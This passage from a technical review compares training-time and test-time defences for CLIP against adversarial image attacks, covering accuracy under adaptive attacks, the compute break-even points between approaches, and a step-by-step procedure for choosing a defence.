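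The complaint about generalisation has the most evidence. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TeCoA raised clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, its training dataset, from 57.6% to 70.9%, but lowered the average on 16 other datasets from 61.5% to 40.3%. Better training reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. AGFT, trained on ImageNet, lowered clean accuracy on other datasets from 66.7% to 61.4%. By comparison, MAC lowered clean accuracy only from 58.9% to 58.7% on ten datasets.

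### Head-to-head results

In their survey, Fu and Zhang compare three trained encoders with three test-time defences on nine datasets, using ViT-B/32 and ten-step PGD attacks at 1/255. The test-time defences AOM and COLA both correct the image embedding. AOM uses a noisy copy of the image to find the direction to correct in. COLA maps the embedding into the space spanned by the class descriptions, then matches image and text features by optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The averages below are calculated from the survey's results.

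| Method | When it acts | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | – | 59.6% | 2.4% |
| TeCoA | Training | 33.9% | 21.1% |
| PMG-AFT | Training | 36.0% | 23.2% |
| FARE | Training | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| AOM | Test time | 56.7% | 34.7% |
| TTC | Test time | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| COLA | Test time | 62.0% | 46.2% |

The test-time defences score higher on both measures, but the trained models they are compared with are weak. Those models' scores almost exactly match those of Xing and colleagues, who fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with a two-step attack. Ma, Liu and Cheng's TeCoA, trained on all of ImageNet, kept 62.3% accuracy on OxfordPets under the same kind of attack, compared with 38.4% in the survey and 57.9% for TTC. On food photographs it kept 28.2%, about twice the survey's 13.9% but far below TTC's 57.8%. AGFT averaged 46.6% under PGD on its own 15 datasets, about the same as COLA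 here.

The FARE baseline is also questionable because its clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is 73.6%, 16 points above undefended CLIP. FARE trains an encoder to reproduce CLIP's original embeddings, so there is no obvious reason for it to classify clean images so much better than CLIP does. Xing and colleagues' version of FARE may therefore differ from the published method.

Kim and Um repeat the comparison on five datasets at 4/255. MAC extends TTC by counterattacking two views of each image, the original and an altered copy. It estimates how badly the attack has damaged each view, adjusts the strength of the counterattack to match, and averages the results.

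| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 67.1% | 0.2% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 47.8% | 13.0% |
| PMG-AFT, trained at 4/255 | 50.8% | 15.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| TTC | 64.4% | 23.9% |
| MAC | 66.6% | 36.8% |

The scores for the trained models are again identical to Xing and colleagues'. On STL-10, MAC leads TeCoA by 73.5% to 31.8%. But Waseda and colleagues' TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet and used the larger ViT-B/16, kept 68.6% accuracy on STL-10 under AutoAttack, so a stronger baseline would probably remove much of MAC's lead.

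### Why attacks on undefended CLIP are too weak

Both comparisons also test the test-time defences against an easier attack. Xing and colleagues attack a fine-tuned encoder with PGD using that encoder's own gradients, but for TTC, PGD uses the gradients of undefended CLIP, and the attacker doesn't know that a counterattack will follow. Kim and Um's main tests work the same way. Fine-tuned encoders also look very robust under these conditions, as the LLaVA captioning test in *Robust CLIP* showed.

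If $D$ is the change a defence makes to a picture, the attacker should look for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss of the complete system, $L(f(D(x+\delta)),y)$. An attack on undefended CLIP raises $L(f(x+\delta),y)$ instead. PGD fits the perturbation closely to one picture and one encoder, so noise, a rotation or a counterattack can make it fail even if the defence does little against a better-designed attack.

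The attack can also reveal the correct answer. Leaving aside the scaling of embeddings to length 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image embedding $z$ is

$$\nabla_z L=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_k p_k\,t_k-t_y\Big),$$

where $t_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The attack therefore pushes the embedding away from $t_y$, the text of the correct class. A defence that estimates this movement and reverses it pushes the embedding towards the correct class, even if CLIP would have misclassified the clean picture.

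Su and Balogh found signs of this in their own results. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a picture was taken, ATAC correctly classified 16.5% of clean pictures and 65.6% of attacked ones. The attack must therefore have changed the answer from wrong to right for at least 49% of the pictures. Across 13 datasets, ATAC averaged 60.2% accuracy on clean pictures and 80.9% on attacked ones.

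They then varied how much the attack depends on the correct label. These averages cover six datasets:

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Ordinary PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Moves the embedding, without using labels | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Steers towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

Raising the attack budget to half the pixel range made ATAC more accurate, because the larger attack made the direction of the correction easier to find. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class were almost as effective as ordinary PGD against undefended CLIP, and they more than halved ATAC's accuracy. An attacker could use them without knowing about ATAC.

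### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Xing and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues for the finding that adaptive attacks can get round test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes another test-time defence for CLIP, also describes existing test-time defences as vulnerable to attacks designed around their mechanisms.

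Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC but report no results for it. The attacker replaces TTC's counterattack with a one-step approximation and maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\|f(x+\delta^0)-f(x)\|),\,y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image the attacker is altering, $\delta^0$ is TTC's random starting noise and $\eta$ is TTC's step size. The attacker can run standard PGD on this expression.

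Su and Balogh did test TTC, along with ATAC, with two adaptive attacks on each. The more effective attack on TTC searches for pictures whose embeddings the counterattack can barely move. The more effective attack on ATAC raises the loss of the whole system, averaged over random transformations, and also makes the drifts of the altered views agree so that ATAC applies its correction. The table compares both defences at 4/255 with the trained encoders from the same paper. The averages for the trained encoders and all the clean averages cover the six datasets in the adaptive test.

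| Defence | Clean | Ordinary PGD | Stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| TeCoA | 32.5% | 6.8% | – |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | 7.6% | – |

TeCoA and PMG-AFT have no separate adaptive score because ordinary PGD already attacks the whole defence. Once the attacker takes the defence into account, ATAC's lead of about 70 points disappears and TTC falls below both trained encoders, even though those encoders are weak baselines. ATAC still has a large advantage on clean pictures. Su and Balogh also count as a benefit that ATAC takes longer to attack than TTC, but 0.65 seconds per picture would deter very few attackers.

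MAC and BaP hold up better, although their own developers designed the attacks. Kim and Um attacked MAC through its whole pipeline, using approximate gradients where exact ones were unavailable. This lowered average accuracy to 17.5%, compared with 45.2% under 100-step PGD. BaP edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked pictures produce a strong signal, and corrects only the pictures whose signal passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues penalised that signal during the attack, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2% at 1/255. Their attack was designed to avoid detection but didn't account for the correction, and it used only ten steps, so a more thorough attack would probably lower accuracy further.

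There seem to be few adaptive tests of test-time defences for CLIP. In their comparisons, Su and Balogh, Kim and Um, and Wang and colleagues do not test either R-TPT or CLIPure against an attack designed for it. Kim and Um report 36.2% for R-TPT under an adaptive attack, but they designed that attack for MAC.

Wang and colleagues tested the two older defences, TTC and R-TPT, against a stronger ordinary attack, the targeted part of AutoAttack at 4/255. Across four groups of datasets, TTC scored 0.6% or less in every group, while R-TPT scored between 23.2% and 42.8%. R-TPT's results therefore seem to depend less on the attack being weak. An attacker who knew about R-TPT could still average the gradient over many random views, as Su and Balogh did against ATAC.

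### When training pays for itself

If training takes $C$ units and a test-time defence takes $c$ units per picture instead of CLIP's usual 1, the extra costs are equal after

$$N=\frac{C}{c-1}$$

pictures. Two epochs of TeCoA on ImageNet with a ten-step attack take about 59 million units. A test-time defence that takes 7 units per picture reaches that total after about 10 million pictures, and one that takes 64 units after about 0.9 million.

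The next table uses measured values of $c$ instead of these assumed ones. Each value is the defence's time per picture divided by that of undefended CLIP in the same test. Su and Balogh timed ViT-B/32 on an RTX A6000, and Wang and colleagues used an RTX 4090, with ViT-B/16 as their default encoder.

| Defence | Timed by | Time relative to CLIP | Break-even, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | Su and Balogh | 5.1 | 14 million |
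| TTC | Su and Balogh | 5.7 | 13 million |
| TTC | Wang and colleagues | 10.1 | 6.4 million |
| BaP, half the pictures attacked | Wang and colleagues | 9.1 | 7.3 million |
| R-TPT | Wang and colleagues | 52 | 1.1 million |
| R-TPT | Su and Balogh | 252 | 0.23 million |

BaP's running time depends heavily on the share of pictures that are attacked. It takes 3.75 milliseconds to process a clean picture, compared with 3.37 for undefended CLIP, and 57 to process an attacked one. If every picture were clean, the break-even point would be over 500 million pictures.

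Kim and Um's times are less useful for this calculation. Their undefended CLIP took 0.06 seconds per picture, 16 times as long as Su and Balogh's, so most of that time probably went on something other than the encoder. This makes their ratios for fast defences (1.3 for TTC and 2.3 for MAC) too low.

Measured in actual GPU time, the break-even point comes sooner than in the table because training processes pictures in large, efficient batches. The ten-epoch TeCoA run took 7.8 GPU-hours on RTX 3090 cards. In Su and Balogh's test, ATAC added 15 milliseconds per picture, TTC added 17 and R-TPT added 913. At those rates, ATAC would use 7.8 GPU-hours after 1.9 million pictures, TTC after 1.7 million and R-TPT after 31,000. A service that classifies one picture per second would reach those totals in 22 days, 19 days and less than nine hours, respectively. A service that also used large batches would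 take longer to break even.

Counting the compute used to develop a training-time defence favours test-time defence. If finding good training settings takes 43 GPU-hours, as the shorter search for AGFT would, ATAC's added compute reaches that total only after about 10 million pictures. But a defender who downloads an encoder that someone else has already fine-tuned spends no compute on training. The calculation also assumes that the defences are equally good, which they rarely are.

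### Combining both kinds of defence

Xing and colleagues also applied TTC to the three encoders they had fine-tuned. The averages are over 16 datasets, attacked with ten-step PGD at 1/255. The attacker knew the fine-tuned weights but not the counterattack.

| Encoder | Clean, alone | Clean, with TTC | Robust, alone | Robust, with TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 59.8% | 2.7% | 39.2% |
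| TeCoA | 40.3% | 39.8% | 26.5% | 29.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 41.9% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 49.9% | 20.0% | 33.9% |

TTC helped all three fine-tuned encoders, but none did as well as the original CLIP with TTC. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned encoders' low sensitivity, which also reduces their response to the changes TTC makes. FARE's encoder stays more sensitive than the other two, which fits its lower robustness without TTC and its larger gain with TTC.

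The ranking could change if the attacker knew about TTC. The original CLIP would have almost no protection left, while a fine-tuned encoder would still have the robustness in its weights. A combined defence might then score close to the encoder alone, unless the attacker could exploit the counterattack. Xing and colleagues did not test this. Combining the two can also help the test-time method. Hedge Defense was designed for adversarially trained models, so its low score on the original CLIP is weak evidence of how it would work on a fine-tuned encoder.

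### A procedure for choosing

A defender can narrow the choice by going through these steps in order:

1. Check the access to the model. Fine-tuning, TTC and R-TPT need its weights or gradients. If a provider returns only embeddings, ATAC and ReACT-CLIP are still possible, because they only need to embed altered copies of the picture.
2. Decide what the attacker is likely to know. CLIP's weights are public, and so are the papers that describe these defences. If a successful attack would do serious harm, assume that the attacker knows the defence and start from a fine-tuned encoder. A test-time defence alone is easier to justify when the main threat is pictures that someone made to fool ordinary CLIP.
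3. Look at the data. If the pictures resemble ImageNet, try an encoder that someone has already fine-tuned. If no suitable encoder exists and labels are unavailable, FARE can train on unlabelled pictures and AdvFLYP on pictures with captions. For satellite or medical images, label at least enough to test the defence, and preferably a few per class for training.
4. Set a limit on the time per picture. A limit of 50 milliseconds would rule out R-TPT on the hardware in these tests but allow ATAC and TTC. BaP would meet it on clean pictures and miss it on attacked ones. A fine-tuned encoder runs at CLIP's normal speed.
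5. Estimate the number of predictions over the life of the model and compare it with the break-even point. For a few thousand pictures, even R-TPT may cost less than a training run. For tens of millions, fine-tuning will usually cost less than ATAC or TTC.
6. Test the remaining candidates on labelled pictures from the task, with an attack that goes through the complete system. Include a fine-tuned encoder with a test-time defence on top if the time limit allows it, and compare clean accuracy as well, since most of the pictures will probably be clean.
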